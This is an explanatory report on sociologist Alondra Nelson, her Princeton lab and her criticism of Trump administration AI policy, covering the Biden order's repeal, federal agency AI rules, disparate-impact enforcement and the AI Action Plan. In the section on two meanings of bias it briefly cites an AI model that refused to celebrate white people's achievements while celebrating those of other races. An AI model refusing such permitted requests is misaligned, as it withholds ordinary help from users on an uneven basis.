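# Alondra Nelson and her lab on the Trump administration's AI policy since 2025

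## Who Nelson is, what the lab does, and the policies in dispute

Alondra Nelson is an American sociologist who led the writing of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (the Blueprint), an October 2022 White House paper on the protections people should have from automated systems. She now directs the Science, Technology, and Social Values Lab (the lab) at the Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research centre in Princeton, New Jersey. Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, she has criticised his administration's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) in interviews, essays and an article in the journal *Science*. Her criticism concerns the repeal of President Biden's main executive order on AI, a national plan that the administration presents as deregulation, and an attempt to override state AI laws.

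### From sociology to the White House

Nelson trained in anthropology and American studies, taught at Yale and Columbia, and joined the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 2019, according to the institute's *Alondra Nelson*. Most of her books are about race, science and medicine. *Body and Soul* (2011) covers the Black Panther Party's fight against medical discrimination, and *The Social Life of DNA* (2016) covers race and reparations after the sequencing of the human genome.

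Nelson entered government through a research project. In 2016 she began a book on Barack Obama's science policy and spent three years interviewing people who had worked in his administration, she told Ghaziani (2024) in *Lead with Your Heart*. By 2020 some of those people were working on the presidential campaign. In 2021 she joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, as its first deputy director for science and society. She performed the duties of the office's director from February to October 2022, according to the University of Oxford's *Alondra Nelson*, and left government in 2023.

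She then became a fellow of the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party, and held that post when she made some of her statements about Trump's policy. From 2024 to 2025 she also sat on the National Science Board, which sets policy for the National Science Foundation, a federal funder of research. Nelson knows firsthand how the Biden policy came about. When she objects to its repeal, she is partly defending her own work, which is a good reason to check her claims against the documents.

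### The lab and its working group

Researchers at the lab study how new science and technology affect people's civil, political and social rights. The Institute for Advanced Study and nine philanthropic funders, including the Ford, MacArthur and Alfred P. Sloan foundations, pay for the work, according to the institute's *ST&SV Lab*. In 2024 Nelson and the journalist Julia Angwin published tests of how leading AI models answered questions about elections, in "Seeking Reliable Election Information? Don't Trust AI". Newer projects cover the political economy of AI and the combined effects of many algorithmic systems on the same people. In another, Nelson and three collaborators read the manifestos of technology investors, as she told Hendrix and Tucker (2026) in *The Edge Dialogues with Dr. Alondra Nelson*.

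The lab's direct work on government policy came mostly from its AI Policy and Governance Working Group. The Institute for Advanced Study lists 37 members, including Nelson. They range from Dan Hendrycks, who warns of catastrophic risks from advanced AI, to Inioluwa Deborah Raji, best known for audits of facial recognition. Several work or have worked at AI companies. The members agree that present harms and future dangers both need urgent attention. They take part in a personal capacity, so the group's submissions do not commit their employers.

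The group made three main submissions. In June 2023 it answered a request for comment from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. In the AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA) on Policy for AI* (2023), the members asked for three things:

- **Evaluation:** developers should test their systems before and after release, and the public should be able to see the relevant results, including any harms.
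- **Access:** qualified outside researchers and auditors should be able to examine the systems, and government should scrutinise the "no audit" clauses with which companies forbid such testing.
- **Disclosure:** developers should document their systems to a common standard, which at a minimum should include the reporting items in the Blueprint's technical companion.

They also suggested that an agency buying an AI tool should hire an independent evaluator at the same time.

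In September 2023 the group sent recommendations on global governance to the United Nations. In March 2024 it wrote to the NTIA again, this time about open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA) on Open Foundation AI* (2024) favoured staged and controlled release, short delays for testing in proportion to the risk, and a general bias towards openness. The group also criticised Biden's order for singling out models by the amount of computing used to train them, arguing that computing power alone is an incomplete measure of risk. Its example was Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator that took far less computing to train than many large language models and still carried risks.

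In September 2024 the lab also hosted a closed session where officials from the US AI Safety Institute, a new federal body for testing AI models, could hear from critics. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024), participants wanted the federal body to explain its mission more clearly and to cover harms from AI already in use as well as threats to national security.

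### Whose criticism it is

All of that work predates Trump's return to office. In April 2025, the newest entry on the lab's own list, the Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications*, was from October 2024. The new administration's request for comment on its AI plan had closed a month earlier, but the list included no response to it. In June 2025, the working group's page, the Institute for Advanced Study's *Papers*, still ended with the March 2024 submission. Both snapshots are older than the administration's plan and its order on state laws, so they do not rule out a later paper.

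One lab document does deal with federal policy under Trump, specifically research funding. The Institute for Advanced Study's *The Public's Science* reports on a December 2025 workshop, part of a joint initiative with the University of California, Santa Cruz. It describes shrinking and erratic federal funding and a government that increasingly sidelines scientific expertise. Most of the rest summarizes the arguments of more than forty participants, including a proposal to make AI companies help pay for basic research. The report does not discuss the repeal of Biden's order, the administration's AI plan or state AI laws.

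In the sources reviewed here, the criticism of Trump's AI policy comes from Nelson herself, not her lab. She speaks for herself in her interviews, and she alone wrote *The mirage of AI deregulation*, an article in *Science* (Nelson, 2026). A July 2025 paper on the use of evidence in AI policy, which she wrote with many others, was not a lab statement either. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) lists that paper among its research.

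Nelson's views are easy to confuse with the lab's because its publication list mixes her essays with the working group's papers. One entry is "The AI Dangers of a Second Trump Presidency", which she wrote with Ami Fields-Meyer in July 2024, before the election. She told Hendrix and Tucker that conversations with collaborators at the lab had shaped her remarks, but that does not make her remarks an institutional position.

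### The Blueprint and the Biden order

The Blueprint's five principles are easier to understand with an example from hiring. Suppose a company receives two thousand applications for a job and uses software to score them, so that a manager sees only the top fifty.

The first principle is that systems should be safe and effective. The company, or the firm that sold it the software, would test whether high scores predict good job performance, both before and after the software went into use. The second is protection from algorithmic discrimination. Someone would check whether the software rejects women, older people or disabled people more often without good reason, and would correct it if so. The third is data privacy, so the software would use only information needed for the hiring decision and would not search applicants' social media. The fourth is notice and explanation, which means applicants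 would learn that software had scored them and why it had turned them down. The last is human alternatives, consideration and fallback. An applicant who thought the score was wrong could ask a person to review it.

The Blueprint was not binding, so a rejected applicant could not sue an employer for ignoring it. But older laws, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, already prohibited discrimination in hiring, whether or not the employer used software.

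A year later, Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (the Biden order) gave force to some of the principles. Three of its main parts matter here.

- **Reporting by developers.** Companies training the most powerful models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Biden relied here on the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets the president demand information from industry.
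- **Standards.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, had to write guidelines for testing AI systems. The AI Safety Institute opened there soon after the order.
- **Safeguards in federal agencies.** The White House budget office had to set minimum practices for any government use of AI that affects people's rights or safety.

The Blueprint had its clearest effect in the third part. The order listed practices that it described as derived from the Blueprint and from a federal guide to managing AI risk. They included consulting the public, reducing discrimination, notifying people that an agency was using AI, and offering human review of adverse decisions. In March 2024 the budget office turned the list into instructions and gave agencies until that December to comply or, in most cases, stop using any AI tool that didn't. A federal agency that screened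 job applicants with software therefore had to follow rules much like those in the example above, but a private employer did not.

The Institute for Advanced Study describes the Blueprint as a cornerstone of the Biden order. That description fits the agency safeguards but overstates the Blueprint's influence on the reporting duty, which came more from concerns about national security. The order also did not discourage officials from using AI. Nelson told Hendrix (2025), in *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy*, that the Biden administration had wanted more AI in more agencies and more staff who understood it.

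### Statutes, agency rules and executive orders

How long each of these protections lasts depends on its legal form. A statute is a law that Congress passes, normally with the president's signature. It can bind companies and private citizens as well as the government, and it stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down.

An agency rule also has the force of law, but a statute must give the agency power over the subject. Most major rules must go through notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposal, considers public comments, and issues a final version with its reasons. This often takes more than a year. Repealing a rule generally requires the same steps, and opponents can challenge the agency's reasons in court.

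An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It needs no vote or public comment, and the next president can revoke it with a signature. Presidents usually add a clause stating that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal legal texts, has this clause from several AI orders. An order can still bind private companies if a statute already gives the president that power, as the Defense Production Act did when Biden required AI companies to report to the government.

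Because Biden had acted by executive order, Trump could undo the order on his first day, but officials had to withdraw or replace the instructions and guidelines agencies had written under it one by one. Trump's own orders are subject to the same limits. A president cannot cancel a state's AI law just by signing an order, because preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, normally requires a statute or a valid agency rule.

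A request for comment is also weaker than notice and comment. Trump's officials asked for the public's views before they wrote their AI plan, and NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the government's page for the replies, has 10,068. Because the plan was a policy document and not a rule, officials had no legal duty to answer them.

### Federal actions since January 2025

Nelson counts company shares, visas and research funding among the ways government controls AI, so measures of those kinds appear below alongside the AI policies.

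- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes the Biden order.
- **23 January 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14179 (the January 2025 order), which calls for a review of work done under the Biden order and for an AI Action Plan.
- **6 February 2025:** OSTP asks the public for ideas for the plan, with a deadline of 15 March.
- **3 April 2025:** The White House budget office replaces Biden's instructions on how agencies use AI.
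- **1 July 2025:** The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strike a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws (the moratorium) from the budget bill.
- **23 July 2025:** The White House publishes "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the Action Plan).
- **22 August 2025:** The chipmaker Intel announces that the federal government will take a stake of about 10 per cent in the company.
- **19 September 2025:** Trump imposes a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers and researchers use.
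- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs the order he had announced as "One Rule" (the December 2025 order), which directs federal agencies to act against state AI laws.
- **July 2026:** OSTP publishes a report that calls for moving billions of dollars from academic research to technology and AI companies, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Parthasarathy comments on new White House science report* (2026).

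## The repeal of Biden's AI order and what became of rights protections

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the Biden order, Nelson called the repeal politically motivated and said it came with "no thoughtful replacement". In *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*, which the Center for American Progress published that day, she described it as payback to Silicon Valley billionaires. She asked whether it had been too much to expect developers to be open about safety testing, or agencies to uphold standards for managing risk. She argued that the repeal would leave Americans unprotected from AI's harms and therefore unable to benefit from it.

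She explained that last step to the Associated Press in *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*, published by The Philadelphia Inquirer. She said that people will adopt AI tools only if someone addresses their worries about privacy, civil rights and safety, and that surveys show Americans distrust AI more than people in most developed countries. But Americans also distrusted AI while Biden's rules were in force, so those surveys cannot show that repealing the rules reduced AI use. An article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, draws a different lesson from similar evidence. In a 2024 survey, 57 per cent of Americans thought businesses could ease public concern by being transparent about how they use AI. The article predicts that large technology companies will respond to that demand, but leaves open whether they will do enough.

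Three days after the repeal, Trump signed the January 2025 order. It required officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and suspend whatever conflicted with the new policy. It also gave the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days to revise its memos on how agencies use and buy AI. In *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025), Nelson called this "backward looking" because agencies would be reviewing work that already helped people with the aim of undoing it. She added that in 60 days the public would learn whose rights and safety the administration thought worth protecting.

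### The March 2025 interview

By March 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Trump had set up, was shrinking agencies and gaining access to their data. In her interview with Hendrix that month, Nelson said the Biden administration had wanted accountability for the AI that agencies adopted, not a government without AI. It had hoped to use federal purchasing to reward companies whose products met democratic standards. She feared that in five years the government would have "more AI and less information and accountability". She said it was already hard to find out whether DOGE had really ended a given programme or grant.

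Nelson's most specific warning was about privacy. Federal agencies hold separate records on people's income, health and benefits, and she said the government had deliberately kept "lanes of privacy" between them so that no one could learn too much about a person. She accused DOGE of discarding those protections and said this could lead to "deep surveillance". On 20 March, four days after the interview appeared, Trump signed an order called "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos", which told agency heads to share and combine unclassified records more freely. The order supports her account of where policy was heading, although investigators sometimes do need to compare agencies' records to find fraud. The protections came mainly from the Privacy Act of 1974, so repealing the Biden order did not itself remove them.

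Nelson also worried about staff cuts. People depend on government at a few critical moments, such as after a hurricane or a death in a military family, and she doubted that AI could replace the employees who help them.

Nelson saw some hope in a shared concern about bias in AI, which she thought was "potentially a bridge". Trump's officials had complained of ideological bias, and she and others had long complained of bias against particular groups. She said the two problems have some of the same technical origins, and that nobody wants to use a system that discriminates against them.

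### What replaced the Biden order

Nelson's claim that there was no replacement was literally true for three days. After that, the answer depends on the protection.

| Protection | Status | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reports from developers of the most powerful models | Ended | Trump revoked the duty on 20 January 2025 |
| Testing, impact assessments and appeals for AI that agencies use | Kept | OMB reissued these rules with a later deadline |
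| Checks on whether agency AI works worse for some groups | Weakened | Agencies must still address unlawful discrimination, but OMB dropped the explicit comparison between groups |
| Notice of adverse decisions by agency AI, and a general right to opt out | Ended | OMB left both out of its new memo |
| Federal advice on discrimination by hiring software | Ended | The employment agency took it down, but the law it explained still applies |
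| Federal action against neutral rules that harm one group more (disparate impact) | Weakened | Trump told agencies to give these cases low priority |
| Private lawsuits over disparate impact in hiring and housing | Kept | Congress would have to change the statutes |
| The federal AI risk framework | Redefined | The Action Plan calls for removing references to diversity, misinformation and climate change |
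| Standards for bias in the language models that agencies buy | Redefined | The standards now concern truthfulness and political neutrality |

The developers' reporting duty supports Nelson's argument most clearly, because it was still in force on the day of the repeal and the January 2025 order did not replace it. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that little is known about how the confidential exchanges between companies and government worked, so it is harder to say how much safety the public lost.

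Much of the rest of the Biden order consisted of one-off tasks that agencies had already finished. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said at the time that the order's work was complete whether or not Trump rescinded it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* likewise judged that the repeal itself had little substantive effect, and expected the changes to OMB's memos to matter more.

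### Safeguards in federal agencies

OMB issued the new memos on 3 April 2025, ten days after the 60-day deadline. In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing rules for the slow adoption of AI in government.

The main memo kept more of Biden's system than that criticism suggests. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires agencies to take extra care with "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and have someone who did not help develop the system review that assessment. They must also monitor the system, train its operators, keep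 humans in charge, offer appeals where appropriate and accept public feedback. An agency that cannot control the risks must stop using the system. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the memo closely followed Biden's guidance, and the law firm Mintz noted in *OMB Issues New Guidance* (2025) that some civil rights and privacy safeguards had survived.

The losses are in the detailed requirements for agencies. Under OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a federal agency that used software to score job applicants had to measure whether the software performed worse for some demographic groups. It also had to check whether apparently harmless information, such as a postcode, was standing in for race. It had to reduce any disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that made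 its decisions less equitable. It had to tell a rejected applicant that AI had led to the decision and, where practicable, let applicants choose a human reviewer from the start.

In the 2025 memo, OMB dropped the explicit comparison between groups, the notice to rejected applicants and the general right to opt out. Agencies must still plan how to reduce unlawful discrimination, and applicants may still appeal. But people who do not know that software rejected them have less reason to appeal, so dropping the notice also weakens that safeguard. OMB also exempted small, temporary pilot programmes from the minimum practices, though agencies should let people opt in or out of a pilot when possible. It replaced the duty to consult affected communities with a duty to offer a way to send feedback.

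Agencies also got more time, as the deadline moved from 1 December 2024 under Biden to 3 April 2026 under Trump. Results were mixed when the second deadline passed, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on all 90 of its active high-impact uses, and the Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. The State Department gave no information on appeals for its two remaining high-impact systems. The Energy Department relabelled two tools as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. Both were general office assistants that may not make decisions about people, so the relabelling was not necessarily evasion.

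The most serious gap was in law enforcement, where FedScoop found that neither the Justice Department nor the Department of Homeland Security had published an updated inventory of its AI. Homeland Security's agents use Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that agencies had had two years to prepare, because the new memo kept a significant number of Biden's practices.

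Overall, this part of the record does not support Nelson's charge. Trump's officials did replace the safeguards, with recognisably the same policy. But they removed several parts closest to the Blueprint, including notice and the choice of a human alternative.

### Discrimination law and the agencies that enforce it

Private employers never had to follow OMB's memos. For them, the nearest thing to the Blueprint was advice from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. *EEOC Scrubs Info On LGBTQ Bias, AI, Diversity From Website* (Cullen, 2025) reported that the commission had taken its AI material offline by 27 January 2025. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), by the law firm Cooley, lists the missing documents. One, from May 2023, advised employers to check whether their AI tools put any protected group at a disadvantage, and another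 dated from May 2022. Both predated the Biden order, so the new leadership could have withdrawn them even if that order had stayed in force. The National Law Review later found one surviving page on AI and disability, but its links to the advice were broken.

The advice had no legal force of its own. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told TechTarget that the commission had only been explaining how existing law applied to selection software. Employers still had the same duties after losing this guidance. Workers can still sue over an employer's use of AI, and some have done so, according to Husch Blackwell's *AI and Workplace Discrimination*.

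The order of 23 April 2025 on disparate-impact liability went further. It concerns rules that look neutral but harm one group more than others, a common problem with software. A hiring program may contain no instruction about race or sex and still reject far more women than men because its makers trained it on past hiring decisions. The program has no intent to prove. A court therefore looks at results, in three steps that the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* sets out:

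1. The rejected applicants must show that the program causes a substantial difference between groups. A small gap is not enough.
2. The employer can defend the program by showing that it serves a genuine business need.
3. The applicants can still win if they identify a less discriminatory method that would meet the same need.

Trump's order rests on the argument that this kind of liability pushes employers into "racial balancing" to avoid lawsuits, according to Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025). The worry has some basis, since an employer who fears a lawsuit might adjust results by race. The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, answers that the law allows considerable differences in results between groups, accepts the business defence and explicitly bans employment quotas.

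Trump could not abolish disparate-impact liability where it rests on statute, but he could tell agencies to stop pursuing it. The Supreme Court recognised this liability in 1971, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) lists instructions to give such cases low priority and to reassess pending investigations and lawsuits. Agency enforcement matters because a rejected applicant rarely has the data to compare groups, and finding a less discriminatory alternative can be expensive.

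The Justice Department's regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act had barred the bodies it funds, including police departments, from practices with a discriminatory effect (disparate impact). The department repealed those regulations on 10 December 2025, with immediate effect and without asking for public comment, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. Only the government had been able to enforce them, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private parties could not sue under them. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from its rules on equal access to credit.

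This supports Nelson's broader prediction that the administration would care less about civil rights in automated decisions, though none of it resulted from repealing the Biden order. It probably affects more people than the repeal did.

### Two meanings of bias

An auditor applying the Blueprint's principle against algorithmic discrimination would look for bias in who gets a job or a loan, while Trump's July 2025 "woke AI" order mainly concerns what language models write.

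In the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), Trump called diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most destructive ideologies in AI. His definition of DEI includes distorting facts about race or sex and the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and neutral. Truthfulness includes indicating uncertainty, and neutrality means that developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

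The order does respond to real failures. One image generator had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope and the American founders. Even Stewart Gloster (2025), a strong critic of the order, concedes in *Trump's Order Against 'Woke AI' Will Create Real Harm* that this was a design failure in Google's Gemini, where an attempt to reduce racial bias made the pictures inaccurate. Trump's other examples include a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. The Blueprint also gives reason to object to that refusal.

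The Action Plan, published the same day, applies the new definition to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary federal guide that companies use to find and reduce problems in their systems. The plan calls for removing the guide's references to DEI, misinformation and climate change. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, warned that this could "preclude" developers from considering discriminatory harms. That is too strong, because developers may still consider these harms if a voluntary guide doesn't mention them. The change will probably matter most for companies that had no reason to test for such harms other than the guide.

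Nelson's bridge was partly realistic at the level of method. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which implements the "woke AI" order, has agencies ask sellers for documentation of their models and a way for users to report bad outputs. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. In 2023, Nelson's working group had asked for public test results and standard documentation. OMB also left the words "such as DEI" out of its restatement of the neutrality principle. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) found that the memo read more like ordinary guidance for high-risk contracts.

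The bridge, which Nelson had offered only as a best case, failed on substance. A language model could answer every political question even-handedly and still rank women's job applications below men's. The new tests could miss this, and the April 2025 order had already told agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results. Trump's language did not invite cooperation either. When he signed the order, he spoke of "woke Marxist lunacy", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). There were already grounds for doubt in March, because the January 2025 order had called for AI free of "engineered social agendas", a phrase that could easily cover the work Nelson wanted to protect.

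### The case for repeal and the problem of fragile protections

The administration mainly argued that the Biden order placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies and threatened American leadership in AI. Supporters such as the investor Marc Andreessen warned that heavy regulation would hold the country back while China moved ahead. There is little evidence that the burden was heavy. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale, told the Associated Press that the order was too long, but he would not name anything harmful in it and strongly agreed with parts of it. The order's main binding requirement for developers was the reporting duty, which applied only to the very largest training runs.

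Critics also argued that regulation favours established companies, because small firms find lawyers and paperwork harder to afford. That objection is fair for many rules but weak here, since only rich companies could train a model large enough to trigger the reports, though the threshold might have caught smaller firms later as computing became cheaper. Nelson, by contrast, told O'Brien and Parvini that the coming policy would show whether there was a level playing field for every developer "or just the tech billionaires".

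The objection about presidential power is stronger. Biden had based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, and critics thought Congress should decide whether to impose such a duty. But the objection does not apply to the safeguards for agencies, because presidents may direct how the executive branch uses software, and Congress had required OMB, through the AI in Government Act of 2020, to issue guidance.

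That statute helps to explain which protections lasted. Trump could end the reporting duty with a signature, and the EEOC could delete its advice from a website. OMB still had to have some policy on agencies' use of AI, but the statute left it wide freedom over what to require, so not every safeguard survived. Private lawsuits over hiring continued because Congress had written the law behind them. Public consultation gave much less security. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) records that officials took public comments on the draft of Biden's memo for a month. Their successors replaced the final version a little over a year later.

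The protections Nelson helped to design were fragile from the start, and their design is partly to blame for their loss. Biden's officials had few alternatives, since Congress passed no broad AI law. Trump's substitutes have the same weakness. A later president could revoke the "woke AI" order, and OMB's memo on that order expires after two years unless the director extends it.

Nelson came close to answering this objection in her interview with Hendrix. She accepted that some of what DOGE built would be hard to undo, but said the speed of the changes showed that a future government could reset expectations just as quickly. Administrations change, she said, and institutions learn to adjust. If the reset concerned civil rights or free expression, people must demand it however hard it was. She explained how a later president could restore the protections, but not how to keep that president's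 successor from removing them again.

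## The AI Action Plan and whether it deregulates AI

Nelson disputed the idea that rules hold AI back three months before the Action Plan came out. In *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative* (Nelson, 2025), written in April 2025 for *The Bridge*, the magazine of the US National Academy of Engineering, she argued that governance is part of innovation.

Nelson criticizes the familiar picture of technology as a hare and policy as a tortoise. She thinks some companies create the gap between the two on purpose. When Uber started, it chose places where the law on new kinds of taxi service was unclear, and it argued that its app put it outside the existing rules. Utah ticketed and fined drivers until Uber and its rival Lyft met state requirements on background checks and insurance. Nelson thinks AI companies do the same thing as Uber when they describe AI as too new for existing law.

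She recommends that regulators start with existing laws. One of her examples is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which in 2024 pursued companies that used AI to deceive people. She wants new laws where existing ones fall short, and she wants officials to keep revising their rules as the technology changes. Her model for these revisions is the federal AI Risk Management Framework, which has version numbers, like software. The Uber story is good evidence that companies exploit gaps in the law. It is weaker evidence for her claim that governance helps innovation, because Uber grew very large while avoiding the rules.

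Nelson had made a similar point in Paris in February 2025, at a dinner for heads of state that Vice President JD Vance also attended. In Reimagining the Internet's *Alondra Nelson, Biden’s Head of Science and Technology Policy, talks AI*, she recalled telling the guests that AI will not benefit people automatically and that someone has to steer it towards good results. That interview came out about a week after the Action Plan, but she did not mention the plan in it. Her main published response to the plan came in January 2026.

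### What the plan removes and what it adds

The Action Plan contains more than 90 federal policies, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America’s AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025). These are recommendations to agencies, so publishing them changed no rules. Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump’s Ambitious AI Action Plan* (2025) noted that many had no timelines or funding. Almost six months later, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) was still asking what might hinder their implementation.

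The White House grouped its proposals under three pillars. Each pillar includes proposals to loosen control and proposals to tighten it, according to *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the copy of the text in AGORA's database of AI policies.

| Pillar | What the White House wants to loosen | What it wants to tighten |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Federal rules and guidance that hinder AI; FTC cases and orders that burden it | Neutrality terms for the language models that agencies buy; disclosure of some datasets by federally funded researchers |
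| Infrastructure | Environmental review and permits for data centres; policy conditions on chip-factory subsidies | Bans on technology from foreign adversaries; security standards for military data centres |
| Diplomacy and security | International AI rules that it considers burdensome | Export controls on chip-making equipment; location checks on advanced chips; screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

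The broadest cut is in the first pillar. The White House told its budget office to work with every agency to find and revise or repeal anything that "unnecessarily" hinders AI, down to policy statements and agreements between agencies. It also ordered a review of every investigation the FTC had opened under Biden, to make sure none relied on a legal theory that unduly burdens AI. Officials were to seek changes to past orders and settlements on the same ground. Nelson had offered the FTC's cases as a model of quick, practical governance, so the plan and her April essay are directly opposed on this point.

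In the second pillar, deregulation can also take away a chance to comment, and people who live near a planned data centre may get less warning of it. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies study a project's likely effects before they approve it, and they often ask the public to comment. The White House wants more "categorical exclusions", which let an agency skip the study, for data-centre work that normally has no significant effect on the environment. It also raised the idea of a national water permit that developers could use without notifying officials before they build.

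Most of the plan's tighter controls concern China and weapons. The United States already controlled exports of the main machines for making chips, and the White House now wanted to control their components too. Allies that refused to follow American controls could face tariffs. Any institution that receives federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. The White House wanted this requirement enforced, whereas a purely deregulatory plan would have relied on voluntary assurances.

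### How others read the plan

Supporters and most critics described the plan in the same terms. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, welcomed the removal of regulatory barriers in *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) and called the plan "a giant leap in the right direction". The industry agreed, at least in the comments the White House collected in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025).

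On the other side, Branch, Beller and Slocum (2025), in *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation*, saw a turn to "aggressive deregulation". The digital rights group Public Knowledge complained in *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* that government was stepping aside for technology companies, though it credited the plan's support for testing AI models and studying how they work. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, treats the loss of oversight as part of a worldwide pattern since 2022. Abiri argues that governments remove safeguards that might slow them down because they fear a rival will dominate AI, but that security calls for stronger rules.

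A few readers came closer to what Nelson would argue. Sullivan and Muse (2025) of the law firm Skadden, in *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, listed deregulation alongside permitting, procurement and export control, and described the federal government as itself driving AI's development and regulation. Mathias Risse of the Harvard Kennedy School called the plan deregulation but stressed that it came from an executive eager to consolidate presidential power.

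### Nelson's rearrangement argument

*Science* published Nelson's article "The mirage of AI deregulation" on 15 January 2026. She explained it a week later on Data & Society's online panel *One Year Later* (2026).

She conceded that the administration had cut rules and had shut down or constrained the work of agencies that used to apply the law to AI, including the FTC and the EEOC. But she said that cutting formal rules had not ended government control. Officials had moved it to other instruments, which is what she means by rearrangement. They buy shares in companies such as Intel and use trade policy to influence who gets chips and minerals. They also decide which foreign researchers receive visas and which research receives federal money. Nelson included the attempts to override state AI laws among these instruments.

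Nelson thought the administration was intervening in AI more aggressively than any other administration had on any issue in at least a generation. That is doubtful, because the government took majority stakes in General Motors and the insurer AIG after the 2008 financial crisis.

Formal rules normally come with notice and comment, publication in the Federal Register (the government's official journal) and the chance of a court challenge. Nelson called these mechanisms "deeply imperfect", but said that the new instruments have none of them and that officials decide in private, at their own discretion. "Who decided that there should be a golden share?" she asked, referring to a share that lets its holder veto certain company decisions.

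She concluded from this that the public loses its say, and that the word "deregulation" makes the loss harder to notice. People who think government has stepped back stop watching it, she argued, when it has only "stepped sideways" into boardrooms, visa offices and funding agencies. She said that less government may sometimes be better, but that government should always be accountable.

Das Goetheanum's *Who Determines the Future of AI?*, a magazine's summary of the *Science* article, reports that funding for research on AI's social and environmental consequences is shrinking while technical development gets priority. If that continues, the public will have less evidence about AI's harms to bring to any consultation that does take place.

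### The Intel stake

The government's purchase of just under 10 per cent of Intel is the clearest case on Nelson's list. According to Intel's August 2025 announcement, the government paid $8.9 billion, using subsidies it had awarded to the company but not yet paid out. Most of that money came from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that funds chip factories. The Action Plan had said a month earlier that such subsidies should bring taxpayers a strong return.

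Nelson is right that no agency gave formal notice of the deal or asked for comments. She is only partly right about publication. As a publicly traded company, Intel had to disclose the main terms to the public, but only after the parties had agreed. No law barred courts from reviewing the deal, but a federal court will hear only someone who can show a specific injury, and paying taxes is rarely enough. A rival chipmaker might qualify, but a citizen who merely thought the deal unwise almost certainly would not.

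How much control the government gained is less clear. It got no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so its shares carry few formal powers. In exchange for them, it gave up its written rights to reclaim money from an earlier grant and to share in certain profits. Das Goetheanum reports that some of the government's recent investments include veto rights, but its ordinary Intel shares do not. The influence may be informal, since Intel's managers will hesitate to close an American factory when the president speaks for one of their largest shareholders. Such influence would fit Nelson's point that this kind of control is difficult to see, but it would also be difficult to prove.

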